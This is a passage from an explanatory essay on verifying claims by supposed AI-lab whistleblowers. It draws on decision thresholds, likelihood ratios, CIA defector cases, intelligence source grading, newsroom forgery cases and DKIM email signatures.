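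Hiring differs from whistleblowing, but the same shift would help known insiders and hurt anonymous ones. An honest engineer who spends a weekend on a careful memo now gets little credit for it. The employers' response also suggests that verifiers should look for evidence a false source can't generate on demand, such as a colleague willing to vouch for the source. Giving up company shares in order to speak is also evidence, since a hoaxer with no shares can't do it.

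These acts work as signals only if a false source would lose more by performing them than it would gain from being believed. Spence's two groups gain the same amount from being believed, but a rival company or a government may gain far more than a prankster would, so an act that deters pranksters may not deter a state. A sacrifice is also evidence that a source is sincere, not that the claim is accurate, as in Lemoine's case.

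### How sure is sure enough?

A probability of 70% doesn't tell a verifier what to do. That depends on which mistake would be worse. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. If the verifier acts on it, the expected loss is (1 − p) × the cost of false acceptance. If the verifier rejects it, the expected loss is p × the cost of false rejection. Acting is better when the first amount is smaller, which rearranges to:

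p > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives this rule for software that sorts cases into two classes, and points out that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may block a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The threshold is 50% only when the two mistakes are equally bad.

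Suppose a safety researcher is deciding whether to run a quick test on a model. If the report is false, the test wastes a day of work, and ignoring a true report does as much harm as losing 40 days. The test is then worth running if the probability that the report is true exceeds 1/41, or about 2.4%. A report from a stranger with no evidence, at 2%, falls just short. If the badge and document raise the probability to 4%, the test is worth running, even though the report is almost certainly false. But if the test would catch the behaviour only half the time, its benefit roughly halves, the threshold rises to about 5%, and the test is no longer worth running.

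Publishing a story requires much more confidence than investigating it. If a false story would do nine times as much damage as a missed true one, the threshold is 90%. The source at 70% falls well short, and even the 89% from when badges were trustworthy would not quite be enough. Platformer makes the same distinction, saying that no good reporter would publish on a single document from an unknown source, but plenty would spend time looking into it.

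The 70% was also only the probability that the person works at the company. If half of the real employees who made such a claim were right about it, and no impostor was, the probability that the story is true would be 35%. Checking employment more thoroughly could never raise it above 50%, so the verifier would have to test the claim itself to get any higher.

Medical theorists have an equivalent rule for when a doctor should treat a patient without a certain diagnosis, although it is not widely used in practice. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment does for the sick and the harm is what it does to the healthy. They warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the stakes. A verifier makes a similar mistake by judging a claim probably true because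 it is alarming, when its seriousness is already counted in the harm of wrongly rejecting it.

The original medical rule applies when no further test is available. A journalist who is 70% confident can usually keep checking instead. One more independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 would raise that confidence to 90%.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the prior or the ratios. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, Meester (2019), a mathematician who advises courts, raises this objection to a colleague's calculation of the strength of a Dutch criminal case. The colleague had given one bundle of evidence a ratio of 5, and Meester asks, "Why 5? Why not 25? Why not 2?" Meester reports that parties submitted such whole-case calculations to Dutch courts at least five times in a few years, and that the courts dismissed every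 one. One court complained that numbers create an impression of objectivity.

The objection is right about the final probability. If the email account in the example has a ratio of 10 instead of 50, the result is 31%, far below the bar for publication. If the ratio is 250, the result is 92%, which clears it. The prior matters just as much. A prior of 15%, about the share of curl's security reports that Stenberg counted as real in April, raises the result from 70% to 95%. Most newsrooms have no such count, and a count from last year may already be wrong.

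Rough likelihood ratios are often enough to choose which check to do next. Each check's ratio multiplies the same starting odds, so ranking the checks doesn't require a prior. If the ratio is between 1 and 3 for a badge photo and between 10 and 250 for control of a work account, the account check comes first. Where the ranges overlap, as they might for an email account and a colleague's word, this method gives no ranking and the verifier has to use judgement.

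Elkan offers some support for rough methods. Classifiers that wrongly treat every clue as independent tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but they usually rank cases correctly. A tip line should be careful about relying on this ranking, because a forger who learned that each attachment raised a tip's score would send many.

Meester still uses Bayesian reasoning, mainly to check the logic of a case, and puts in numbers only when they have a proper basis. He agrees that it helps people notice when they have ignored the dependence between pieces of evidence. That seems the right use for it here. A verifier who can't defend the figure of 20 for a badge can still ask whether the same person made the badge and the document.

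## What have intelligence services learned from assessing defectors?

Intelligence services have long had to decide whether strangers who offer them secrets are genuine. The CIA once locked up a defector who was probably genuine, and it later relied on an informant who invented his story. Enough of its files are now public to follow how its officers reasoned in both cases.

### The Nosenko case

Yuri Nosenko was an officer in the KGB, the Soviet security service. In June 1962, on a trip to Geneva, he offered to sell information to the CIA, and Tennent Bagley became his main case officer. Nosenko then went home. He returned to Geneva in January 1964, two months after the assassination of President Kennedy, and this time asked to defect. Lee Harvey Oswald, the accused assassin, had lived in the Soviet Union for two and a half years. Nosenko said he had seen the KGB's file on Oswald and that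 the KGB had never recruited him.

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB major who defected in 1961, had already warned the CIA that the KGB had agents inside Western intelligence services and would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed him and came to attribute many separate events to a vast Soviet deception. Nosenko seemed to fit the warning. Some of his leads overlapped with Golitsyn's but pointed to less alarming conclusions, and his account of Oswald was what Moscow would want Americans to believe. He also falsely claimed a higher rank and, so that the CIA would take him at once, invented a telegram ordering him back to Moscow.

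In April 1964 the CIA locked Nosenko up without charge. It held him for more than three years, partly in a windowless concrete cell built for the purpose. John Hart, who later studied the case for the agency, told Congress in 1978 that officers had planned to tell Nosenko he had failed his first lie-detector test whatever the result. Nosenko never confessed to being a plant. In 1968 the CIA's Office of Security reviewed the evidence again and concluded that he was genuine, and the agency later employed him as a consultant and lecturer.

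Hart's study, *The Monster Plot*, which the CIA completed in December 1976, at first left out the names of the officers involved. Hart restored them because the agency had not been united in its decisions about Nosenko. The study hardly covers the FBI. This is a serious gap because the FBI had opened espionage cases based on Nosenko's leads and so held some of the best evidence in his favour.

Nosenko was a real KGB officer, but that did not guarantee that what he said about Oswald was true. In 1979, a House committee that had reinvestigated the Kennedy assassination concluded that he had lied about Oswald to the committee or to his first questioners. It could not determine whether he was a plant.

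### Motive and anomalies

Capable CIA officers studied the defector Yuri Nosenko for years and came to opposite conclusions about whether he was genuine. In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who later became known for his work on the psychology of analysis, traced the disagreement to five methods his colleagues had used, and he judged Nosenko genuine. Heuer had a personal stake in the question, because by 1975, according to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he feared that his position in the affair would stop him from advancing in operations. The five methods he identified are still useful to someone who disagrees with his verdict.

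Asking about motive means asking who would gain by sending the defector. Nosenko's critics suspected that the KGB might have sent him to protect agents inside the CIA whom Golitsyn's leads could expose, or to hide a connection with Oswald. These suspicions were reasonable, but the critics came to treat them as evidence. Moscow would also have welcomed the CIA imprisoning a real defector, so its interests were consistent with Nosenko being either genuine or a plant.

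Almost any tip about a large AI lab would benefit someone, if only a rival. If nine in ten genuine tips would benefit some outsider, and every planted one would, then learning that a tip benefits an outsider barely changes the odds that it is genuine (a likelihood ratio of 0.9). Knowing who would benefit is more useful for choosing what to check, such as whether the source has ties to that company. The source's own reasons for speaking are a separate question, best explored in an interview.

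In the anomalies approach, assessors look for errors and contradictions in the source's story. Nosenko's had plenty, including the false rank and the invented telegram, and his interrogators took them as signs of a KGB script. But a genuine defector who wants asylum also has reason to exaggerate, and the KGB could have given its agent a more consistent story. An anomaly counts against a source only if a false source is more likely than a genuine one to produce it.

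Assessors also created some of the anomalies themselves. In March 1964, CIA officers wrote that Nosenko had supplied so little useful intelligence for a man of his background that this alone cast doubt on him. A later review found the statement wrong. Three people in the clandestine service had the experience to assess what he had provided, but nobody had consulted them.

Many honest people inflate their job titles or confuse two model versions, so a claimed AI insider who does either may still be genuine. A badge of a kind the company has never issued is much harder to explain innocently. To judge cases in between, the verifier needs someone who knows the workplace, because an outsider can mistake ordinary lab practice for an anomaly or miss a real one.

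### Comparing a source with one already trusted

Heuer's litmus test compares a new source with one whose reliability is already established. Angleton treated Golitsyn as the established source, so anyone who contradicted Golitsyn or supported Nosenko looked false to him. The method passed on all of Golitsyn's errors and made them hard to discover, because Angleton distrusted the people who could have pointed them out.

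Choosing a different reference source does not remove the problem. Vitaly Yurchenko, another KGB officer, defected in August 1985 and said that Nosenko had been genuine. Yurchenko also identified two Americans who had sold secrets to Moscow: Ronald Pelton, who went to prison, and the former CIA officer Edward Lee Howard, who fled to the Soviet Union. Those leads seem to make Yurchenko an excellent reference, but he slipped away from the Americans later that year and returned to the Soviet Union. Anyone who thinks he was a plant all along will give no weight to what he said about Nosenko.

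A claimed AI insider's account is better checked against facts that have never been public and that a confirmed former employee has already described, such as how a team handles failed safety tests. Published material is a poor reference because the company chose what to disclose and a forger can copy it. A mismatch with the former employee's description shows only that one of the two accounts is wrong, and the former employee may have left before the practice changed.

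### What the secrets cost

One way to assess a defector is to work out what the supposed sender would lose if the source were a plant. Nosenko told the CIA about microphones in the American embassy in Moscow and gave leads to Soviet agents in several countries. His supporters argued that the KGB would not have sacrificed so much. His critics replied that Golitsyn had already given the CIA leads to some of it and that other agents had lost their access. That was a fair objection, and it could be checked item by item. Those who believed in a larger plot went further and reasoned that the more the KGB gave away, the bigger the deception it must be preparing, so nothing Nosenko handed over could count in his favour.

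Britain's wartime Double-Cross System shows why true information does not prove that a source is genuine. MI5, the British security service, controlled nearly all the German agents in Britain and used them to send reports to their German handlers. The Germans would have dropped an agent whose reports kept turning out to be wrong, so much of what MI5 sent was true. Its officers picked facts that the Germans already knew, could easily discover or would receive too late to use. Its most famous agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo. In the early hours of D-Day, Pujol's radio operator tried to warn the Germans of the invasion, too late for them to do much about it. The warning made the Germans trust Pujol more, and three days later he told them that Normandy was a diversion and the main attack would come elsewhere.

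Pujol had begun as a fabricator working alone. British officials turned him away more than once, so he offered to spy for the Germans. From Lisbon, he sent them reports about life in Britain, which he had never visited, using a guidebook and other public sources. He and MI5 later invented a network of 27 sub-agents, whose reports looked to the Germans like independent corroboration.

The Double-Cross method can be expressed in terms of likelihood ratios. Suppose 80% of genuine sources and 80% of plants would reveal a true fact that is harmless to the plant's sender. The ratio is 1, so confirming the fact doesn't help a verifier tell the two apart. If 20% of genuine sources but only 1% of plants would reveal something the sender badly needs to keep secret, the ratio is 20. A verifier should therefore check whether each confirmed detail was already public, about to become public or no longer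 important when the source revealed it. A new model's name is weak evidence if the source gives it the day before launch, even though the launch confirms it.

The calculation also depends on who might have sent the source. A lab that planted a false source to embarrass a newspaper would hurt itself by revealing a real, unpublished safety failure, but a rival that had stolen the same information would lose nothing by revealing it. A secret that damages the accused lab is therefore good evidence that the lab did not send the source, but weak evidence that no one else did.

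### Predictions made in advance

In the predictive test, an analyst works out what should happen if each explanation is true, then waits to see what does. If the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect a senior Soviet agent in the CIA, later defectors or investigations should have exposed that agent. Angleton searched for a long time without finding one, and most of the later Soviet sources who spoke about Nosenko supported him. This evidence favored the answer Heuer accepted, but it took years to emerge, so the test would have been little use to an officer who had to decide in 1964.

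A verifier can sometimes check an AI insider's predictions within days. The source might predict that the company will withdraw an internal model on a certain date, or that a particular phrase will make a public model behave differently. The verifier should write the prediction down before checking it and ask how easily an outsider could have guessed it. A correct date proves only that the source, or someone advising the source, knew the schedule. A correct prediction about the model's behaviour is stronger evidence because it bears on the allegation itself.

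Failed predictions have to count too, and believers often get this wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, CIA analysts thought the country had mobile biological weapons plants. A memo for a senior policymaker said that years of fruitless searching by United Nations inspectors indicated that the plants were well hidden. Suppose well-hidden plants would have escaped the inspectors 80% of the time. If there were no plants, the searches would have failed every time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8, which makes the failed searches weak evidence against the plants. Even if Iraq could have hidden the plants perfectly, the ratio would only rise to 1, and the failed searches would not be evidence either way.

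### Bagley's dissent

Bagley never accepted that Nosenko was genuine, and he set out his reasons in *Spy Wars* (2007). When he read Golitsyn's file soon after the Geneva meetings of 1962, he was struck by how often Nosenko's information concerned the same cases but pointed away from Golitsyn's conclusions. He also found that Nosenko, who said he had helped supervise KGB work against the American embassy in Moscow, did not know about important events involving the people he was supposed to be watching. Bagley later said that retired KGB officers had told him privately that the defection was staged.

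Bagley had run the interrogation and so had a reputation to defend, and recollections that retired intelligence officers shared decades later are weak evidence without documents. The gaps in job knowledge are harder to dismiss, because vanity explains why someone would claim too high a rank but not why a supervisor would know so little about his own section. Nosenko's defenders often answered by listing the spies he had helped to expose, which did not explain those gaps. The two camps used different tests and largely ignored each other's arguments.

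Nosenko may have been a real KGB officer who exaggerated his jobs. That would explain both his valuable leads and his strange ignorance, although not why his leads overlapped so much with Golitsyn's. Interrogators who thought he had to be either a plant or an honest defector were likely to miss this possibility. If a claimed insider cannot describe their own team's routine, a verifier should likewise consider whether the person is a real employee exaggerating their role before deciding that they are an impostor.

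The CIA may also have lost other sources because of the affair. William Colby, who became its director in 1973, thought that suspicion had paralysed its Soviet operations. The CIA study could not confirm this, because its author had no time to examine the effect in depth and the people he consulted disagreed. Such losses are also hard to measure because volunteers who never get a reply usually leave few records.

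### Believing Curveball

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports in which he described Iraqi trucks equipped to make biological weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* recounts how Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, showed illustrations of the trucks at the United Nations in February 2003 and described an accident that had killed 12 Iraqis. Curveball was the main source for both.

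After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that the trucks had existed. Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began, and travel records placed him outside Iraq at the time of the accident. In 2011 he publicly admitted that he had made the story up. The CIA had already suspected that he wanted permanent asylum, and it found no sign that any organisation had directed him. Investigators looking for a foreign plot would have missed this motive.

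American officers could not question Curveball until March 2004. The German service that handled him said he refused to speak to Americans and, several times, that he spoke no English. An American official who met him once, in May 2000, found that he spoke excellent English and had a terrible hangover. An honest witness may drink, so his English mattered more than the hangover. It meant the handlers' reasons for refusing access were unreliable.

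Nobody in the American system took responsibility for checking Curveball. The DIA's human-intelligence branch thought its role was to pass reports along, and assumed that a source was validated if analysts found his reports credible. The analysts could judge only the reports, which were detailed, technically sound and consistent with what they already believed. American contractors even reproduced his design and confirmed that it worked. This evidence made the trucks plausible but did not show that he had ever seen one.

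At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA operations officer argued that the supposed corroboration proved that the defector had been to a location, not that he knew of any weapons work there, and that some of his knowledge could have come from published material. She added that his reporting had improved markedly over time, then fallen off once he had the equivalent of a green card. An analyst replied that he was detailed, accurate and supported by another source, and the analyst's view prevailed. Employees at AI labs can also describe a real building, a real team and a feasible experiment without having seen the misconduct they allege.

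Satellite pictures directly contradicted Curveball by showing a wall across the route he said the trucks used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them, and set the problem aside. When CIA interviewers finally asked Curveball about the wall, he could not explain it. The question could have been asked as early as 2001. A verifier who can send a source only one question should ask about a conflict like this between the source's account and independent evidence.

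The wording of official assessments hid how little support there was for the claim about mobile plants. The main American estimate of October 2002 attributed it to multiple sources, but the sources other than the main one had supplied only one report each. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report. Analysts started using the report again two months later, and it ended up in Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended meetings on the speech but did not realise that the material came from the same man. A newsroom or regulator can avoid this by attaching a warning to every file from a discredited source, because people won't remember which files those are.

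The estimate also called Curveball "credible". The word apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

Curveball's German handlers later told the Los Angeles Times that his information was often vague and mostly second-hand, and that they had made clear they could not verify it. The US commission that investigated the failure interviewed neither the handlers nor Curveball. Each government had reasons to blame the other, and senior CIA officials also disputed their colleagues' accounts of who had warned whom. But in none of these accounts did anyone confirm Curveball's story before Powell used it.

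Late in the same period, a much simpler check was enough to expose forged documents. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The State Department's analysts doubted them almost at once, but the CIA did not examine them for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it quickly identified them as forgeries. The letterhead was wrong, words were misspelled, and one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which a quick look at a calendar would have shown was a Friday.

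### Turning away Tolkachev and Mitrokhin

In January 1977 Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who worked on radar for Soviet military aircraft, approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station and dropped a note into his car asking for a confidential meeting. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) describes how the CIA left his first five approaches unanswered.

CIA headquarters was wary because the KGB often sent false volunteers to identify CIA officers and have them expelled, and Tolkachev's first note gave neither his name nor any sign of what he knew. After Tolkachev's third approach, the Moscow chief asked for permission to park his car in a spot the note had suggested, so that Tolkachev could hand over more details. Headquarters refused. In December Tolkachev sent two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Evaluators found them highly interesting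 but not damaging enough to the Soviet Union to justify the risk of a meeting.

Headquarters changed its mind partly by luck. In February 1978 the Pentagon told the CIA that it badly wanted intelligence on Soviet aircraft electronics, which Tolkachev had offered. That month he passed another note, explaining that he was afraid to identify himself on paper and that without his identity "for security reasons you are afraid to contact me". So the note gave all but the last two digits of his telephone number, and he then stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood with a digit on each. An officer's wife drove past and read them. In March he gave his full name and 11 pages of material, and said that he would give up if he got no answer.

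The CIA held its first face-to-face meeting with Tolkachev on New Year's Day 1979, almost two years after his approach at the petrol station. He brought 91 pages of notes. American specialists found that the notes matched satellite photographs and intercepted communications wherever they could be compared, and military officials later said his information had saved them up to five years of research. Royden, a former senior CIA counterintelligence officer, calls the early caution justified. It was understandable, but the agency nearly lost Tolkachev, and it refused an easy intermediate step from which it might have learned more. Soviet authorities arrested him in 1985, after Howard reportedly betrayed him, and executed him the next year.

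Vasili Mitrokhin, a retired KGB archivist, had spent years secretly copying files by hand. In 1992 he reportedly took samples to an American embassy in the Baltic states, where CIA officers thought the notes might be fakes and sent him away. British diplomats listened to him, and Britain's foreign intelligence service brought him, his family and his archive to Britain later that year. The Americans had reason to be wary, since anyone can write out a false document by hand. But the notes' appearance mattered less than the people they named, whom investigators could look into. One was Melita Norwood, a British secretary who had passed nuclear secrets to Moscow and who admitted it to journalists in 1999.

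Tolkachev and Curveball both supplied detailed technical material, and at first American officers could question neither of them. The difference in treatment probably had much to do with who would suffer from a mistake. If Tolkachev was a fake, the Moscow office would lose an officer and Washington would have a diplomatic row, so headquarters demanded a great deal of proof. The people who forwarded Curveball's reports risked very little, and the reports supported what analysts already expected. Similarly, a reporter who fears a lawsuit may demand too much proof from an AI insider, and a researcher who already expects models to deceive may demand too little for a story about deception.

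### Grading the source and the information

Many Western services record these judgements with the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. An officer gives the source a letter and the information a number.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible, with confirmation from other sources |
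| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The two grades are supposed to be independent. A trusted source can pass on an improbable rumour (A5), and a known liar can report something that others have confirmed (E1). F is for a source with no record, rather than one worse than E, so nearly every AI whistleblower would get an F on first contact.

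In practice, people struggle to grade the source and the information separately. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reviews older research in which officers mostly chose matching pairs such as B2 and C3, and seemed to base the number on the source's letter. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains read reports with different grades and judged which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They also gave a probability for each pair of grades. In a third of cases, their two sets of answers conflicted or did not clearly agree.

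Kelly and colleagues then asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to rate information from its grades alone. The analysts rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information but A5 as more trustworthy, so the wording of the question changed which grade mattered more. The difference in accuracy ratings may be fragile, because it disappeared with less extreme pairs of grades and did not appear among 175 members of the public. The effect on trustworthiness was more consistent. An editor who asks colleagues whether they trust a tip may therefore mostly learn what they think of the tipster, and should ask separately whether the claim is likely to be true.

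Researchers disagree about whether conflicting grades also make people less consistent. *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) found that analysts who rated the same pair twice gave more similar answers when the letter and number agreed. Kelly and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, used larger samples and scored the gap between answers differently. Their analysts were most consistent when the grades partly agreed and least consistent when they agreed fully. They suspect that the earlier study's scoring method produced its result, so there is no firm basis for advice on this point.

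Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* that schemes grading a source with a letter and a claim with a number hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They recommend replacing these schemes with guidelines suited to the context. The case is even stronger for AI insiders. The letter is meant to reflect a source's past performance, but most whistleblowers speak only once and so have no record to grade. It would also combine employment, access and honesty into a single grade. A verifier could still judge the source and the claim separately, but write a sentence of reasons for each judgement. An editor would learn more from "Former colleague confirms she worked on evaluations; nobody else has seen the logs" than from a grade of C3.

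### How far the comparison goes

A newspaper or a small research group has few of a spy agency's resources. The CIA could compare Tolkachev's notes with satellite photographs and intercepted messages, and spend two years deciding whether to meet him. It also had other agents to ask and decades of files on how the KGB worked. A reporter may have only a few former employees to call, while a competitor works on the same story. A regulator with legal powers can demand records from the company, but it must be willing to reveal that it is investigating.

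Verifiers also can't detain anyone, but this is less of a handicap than it sounds. Nosenko did not confess during more than three years of confinement, and his interrogators remained as divided as before. The review that cleared him came after the CIA had moved him to better conditions and questioned him without hostility.

Verifiers of AI lab whistleblowers also face different opponents. Running a false defector used to require an organisation with real secrets to give away and officers to manage the deception, so it made sense for services to ask what Moscow was planning. A prankster with a chatbot may have no plan for a verifier to work out.

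A researcher with access to the right version of a model can sometimes test an insider's claim by trying the input the insider describes. The CIA had no comparable way to check whether the KGB had approached Oswald during his years in the Soviet Union. But the test has to match the allegation. The contractors who built Curveball's design proved that such a plant could work, but not that Iraq had one. Similarly, a researcher who trains a secret trigger into a different model shows only that the allegation is technically possible.

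## How have newsrooms authenticated leaks and caught false sources?

Newsrooms usually have only days to check a leak, and they can't intercept anyone's messages. But when they get it wrong, they often have to explain publicly what they checked, so their cases are easier to study than most intelligence files.

### CBS and the Killian documents

On 8 September 2004, eight weeks before a presidential election, CBS reported that George W. Bush had received special treatment in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s. The report relied on four memos that appeared to come from Jerry Killian, one of Bush's commanders, who had since died. Critics soon objected that the memos looked as if they had been written on a modern word processor. CBS defended its story for 12 days before conceding that it could not authenticate the memos. It then asked Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general,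 and Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press, to investigate.

CBS News' *CBS Ousts 4 For Bush Guard Story* summarises their 224-page report, which listed ten serious defects, including several failures to make ordinary checks. The memos came from Bill Burkett, a retired Guard officer, and CBS had not looked into his controversial background. Burkett had said that another Guardsman gave him the papers, but CBS did not interview that man before airing the story, so it did not know where the memos had been for thirty years. Burkett later admitted that he had lied about how he got them.

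CBS also told viewers that an expert had authenticated the memos, but he had vouched for only one signature on one memo, and he was working from photocopies. Anyone with a genuine letter from Killian could have copied his signature onto a new page.

The producer, Mary Mapes, relied heavily on a phone call to Bobby Hodges, Killian's former commanding officer. She read him the memos aloud, so he could judge their content but not their typeface, and she understood him to confirm them. Hodges denied confirming them. The memos described Bush disobeying an order to take a physical examination, and Hodges said he had told Mapes he believed Killian had never given anyone such an order. He saw the papers only after the broadcast, concluded that they were bogus and told CBS so on 10 September.

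CBS interviewed Killian's former secretary, Marian Carr Knox, a week after the broadcast. She thought the memos were fakes but said they reflected Killian's view of Bush. Her recollection might have supported a more modest story, but it did not authenticate the memos. The panel found that once the team felt the content was true, proving the documents genuine seemed less important to them. An AI researcher who already suspects a lab of hiding a failed safety test could make the same mistake with a document that looks like the test report.

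CBS aired the story only three days after getting some of the memos. On 10 September the president of CBS News ordered a review of what the document examiners and confidential sources had said, but nobody carried it out. The panel recommended that when critics challenge a report, a separate team should investigate, led by someone who did not work on the original story. The panel did not declare the memos forged, but CBS was still at fault for presenting them as real without establishing that they were.

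### How the Washington Post caught Jaime Phillips

In November 2017 the Washington Post reported an allegation that Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate in Alabama, had initiated a sexual encounter with a 14-year-old. Early the next morning Beth Reinhard, one of the story's reporters, received an email hinting at another story about Moore. The sender eventually gave her name as Jaime Phillips. She said Moore had gotten her pregnant in 1992, when she was 15, and had driven her to Mississippi for an abortion.

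A secret relationship from 25 years earlier is very hard to check, so the reporters also checked what Phillips had told them about herself, according to the Post's own account, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Woman approached Washington Post with false tale about Roy Moore* (2017). Phillips said she had spent only one summer in Alabama, but her mobile number had an Alabama area code. This was only weak grounds for suspicion, because people get phone numbers in many ways. She also said she worked at a mortgage company in New York state, but when Reinhard called, the company said it had no employee of that name. Then Alice Crites, a Post researcher, found a fundraising page on which a Jaime Phillips announced a new job in "the conservative media movement". The name is fairly common, but one of the page's two donors had the same name as Phillips's daughter.

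Another reporter, Stephanie McCrummen, took a printout of the page to a restaurant and asked Phillips to explain it while Post videographers filmed. Phillips said the job had been with the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, and had fallen through. She said Kathy Johnson had interviewed her, but the site's executive editor later told the Post that nobody by that name worked there. McCrummen's question had given Phillips a fair chance to explain, and her answer gave the Post a new claim to check.

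None of this revealed who had sent her. The following Monday, Post reporters saw Phillips walk into the offices of Project Veritas, a group that uses false identities and hidden cameras to embarrass news organisations. The Post then published her off-the-record remarks, arguing that she had obtained the off-the-record agreement in bad faith.

Phillips had repeatedly asked the reporters to assure her that her story would make Moore lose. A genuine accuser might want that too, so the request was poor evidence against her. But a reporter who gave the assurance would have given Project Veritas a damaging recording. Reinhard answered that she couldn't predict the effect and that the paper would have to check the facts. Verifiers should assume that a source might publish the whole conversation.

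Phillips had also spent months preparing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Endeavor to infiltrate Washington Post dates back months* (2017) reports that, starting in July, she joined two dozen networking groups, many of them for journalists. She could have pointed to people in Washington who knew her. Similarly, someone who has attended AI safety events for six months may know many people in the field without having any connection to a lab.

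The Post was lucky that Phillips used her real name and left the fundraising page online until the interview. A plant with an invented name would have left less for reporters to find. The Post's call to her supposed employer would also be risky to repeat with an AI lab, because asking about a named employee could alert the lab to a genuine source.

### Forgeries made from real documents

In July 2017 the television host Rachel Maddow told viewers that someone had sent her programme a forged report attributed to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. It purported to show a member of Donald Trump's campaign working with Russia on its interference in the 2016 election. Maddow's team had noticed typos and odd spacing. More usefully, current and former officials advised that this type of document would not name the campaign member, according to the Washington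 Examiner's *Rachel Maddow reveals ‘red hot’ Trump-Russia document likely a fake*.

Mediaite's *Someone ‘Is Shopping Carefully Forged Documents’ to Try to Discredit News Outlets* reports that Maddow called the document a "cut and paste forgery". The forger had apparently started from a genuine NSA report that Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, had leaked to the news site The Intercept. The layouts matched well, but the match was worthless as evidence because the real report was already public. The officials' objection helped because it concerned what the NSA would put in such a document. Democracy Now!'s *Whistleblowers Shouldn't Be Prosecuted Like Spies* quotes a clip in which Maddow allowed that the officials might be wrong.

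The file's metadata (information stored about a file, such as when it was created) led to a second mistake. The forgery's creation time was a few hours earlier than The Intercept's article, which seemed to mean that the forger had seen the NSA report before the public did. Washington Free Beacon's *The Intercept* (2017) describes evidence from Glenn Greenwald, one of The Intercept's founders, that someone had altered the published file. emptywheel's blog post *The Back Story for Why Reality Winner Is Still in Jail* (2017) had to correct its own discussion of the times, because the forgery had the same creation time as the file The Intercept uploaded. The forger's copy had kept the original's timestamp, so anyone with an internet connection could have made it, and there was no reason to look for a culprit with access to secrets.

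A creation time can therefore mislead even when nobody has tampered with it, and a forger can change it with free software. Metadata is more useful when it contradicts the source. If an insider claims to have exported a test log in March but the file records a software version released in June, a reporter can ask the insider to explain the discrepancy.

The Macron leaks mixed false material with real documents on a much larger scale. On 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of France's presidential election, someone released 15 gigabytes of data stolen from people around the candidate Emmanuel Macron. According to *The “Macron Leaks” Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019), none of it came from Macron himself, but the leak's hashtag appeared in almost half a million tweets within a day. Berlin Policy Journal recounts that the hackers had found nothing incriminating, so they altered some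 of the files. One fake message hinted at cocaine by reminding somebody to "buy c. for the boss". The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) blamed a Russian military hacking group for attempts to destabilise the 2017 elections.

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, named this technique in *Tainted Leaks* (2017). John Scott-Railton, who worked on the study, described the method in a Citizen Lab statement as planting "fakes in a forest of facts". Hackers tricked the journalist David Satter into giving them access to his email, then released one of his documents with changes that made him appear to be paying Russian journalists for critical articles. The researchers exposed the changes by comparing the published version with Satter's original.

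Checking a random sample is a poor way to catch a fake planted among real documents. If one email in a leak of 20,000 is fake, a reporter who verifies 100 at random has a 1 in 200 chance of including it, so 100 successful checks are almost no evidence that every email is real. The fake is also likely to be the most newsworthy email, since the forger made it for that purpose. A reporter should start by verifying the item the story depends on.

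The victim of a hack can plant false material too. CSIS's *The Macron Leaks* reports that Mounir Mahjoubi, who ran Macron's digital operations, boasted that the campaign had forged documents for the hackers to steal. This made the whole leak harder to trust, including the parts that were true. An AI company could do the same, so proving that a file came from its server wouldn't prove that the contents are true. The company could also falsely claim to have planted an embarrassing file that was real.

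### How a DKIM signature works

Most documents contain nothing that would show that a sentence had been changed, but many emails do, because the sending mail server adds a DKIM signature. This is a cryptographic stamp designed to help receiving servers reject spam and messages with forged sender addresses.

1. The sending server computes a fingerprint of the message body, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a word.
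2. It combines this fingerprint with selected header lines, which always include the sender's address and usually the recipient, subject and date. It signs the result with a private key that only the domain's mail operator should hold.
3. It adds the signature to the email's header, along with the name of the domain and a label identifying the key.
4. Anyone who has the complete message can use that label to look up the matching public key, which the domain publishes online, and test the signature.

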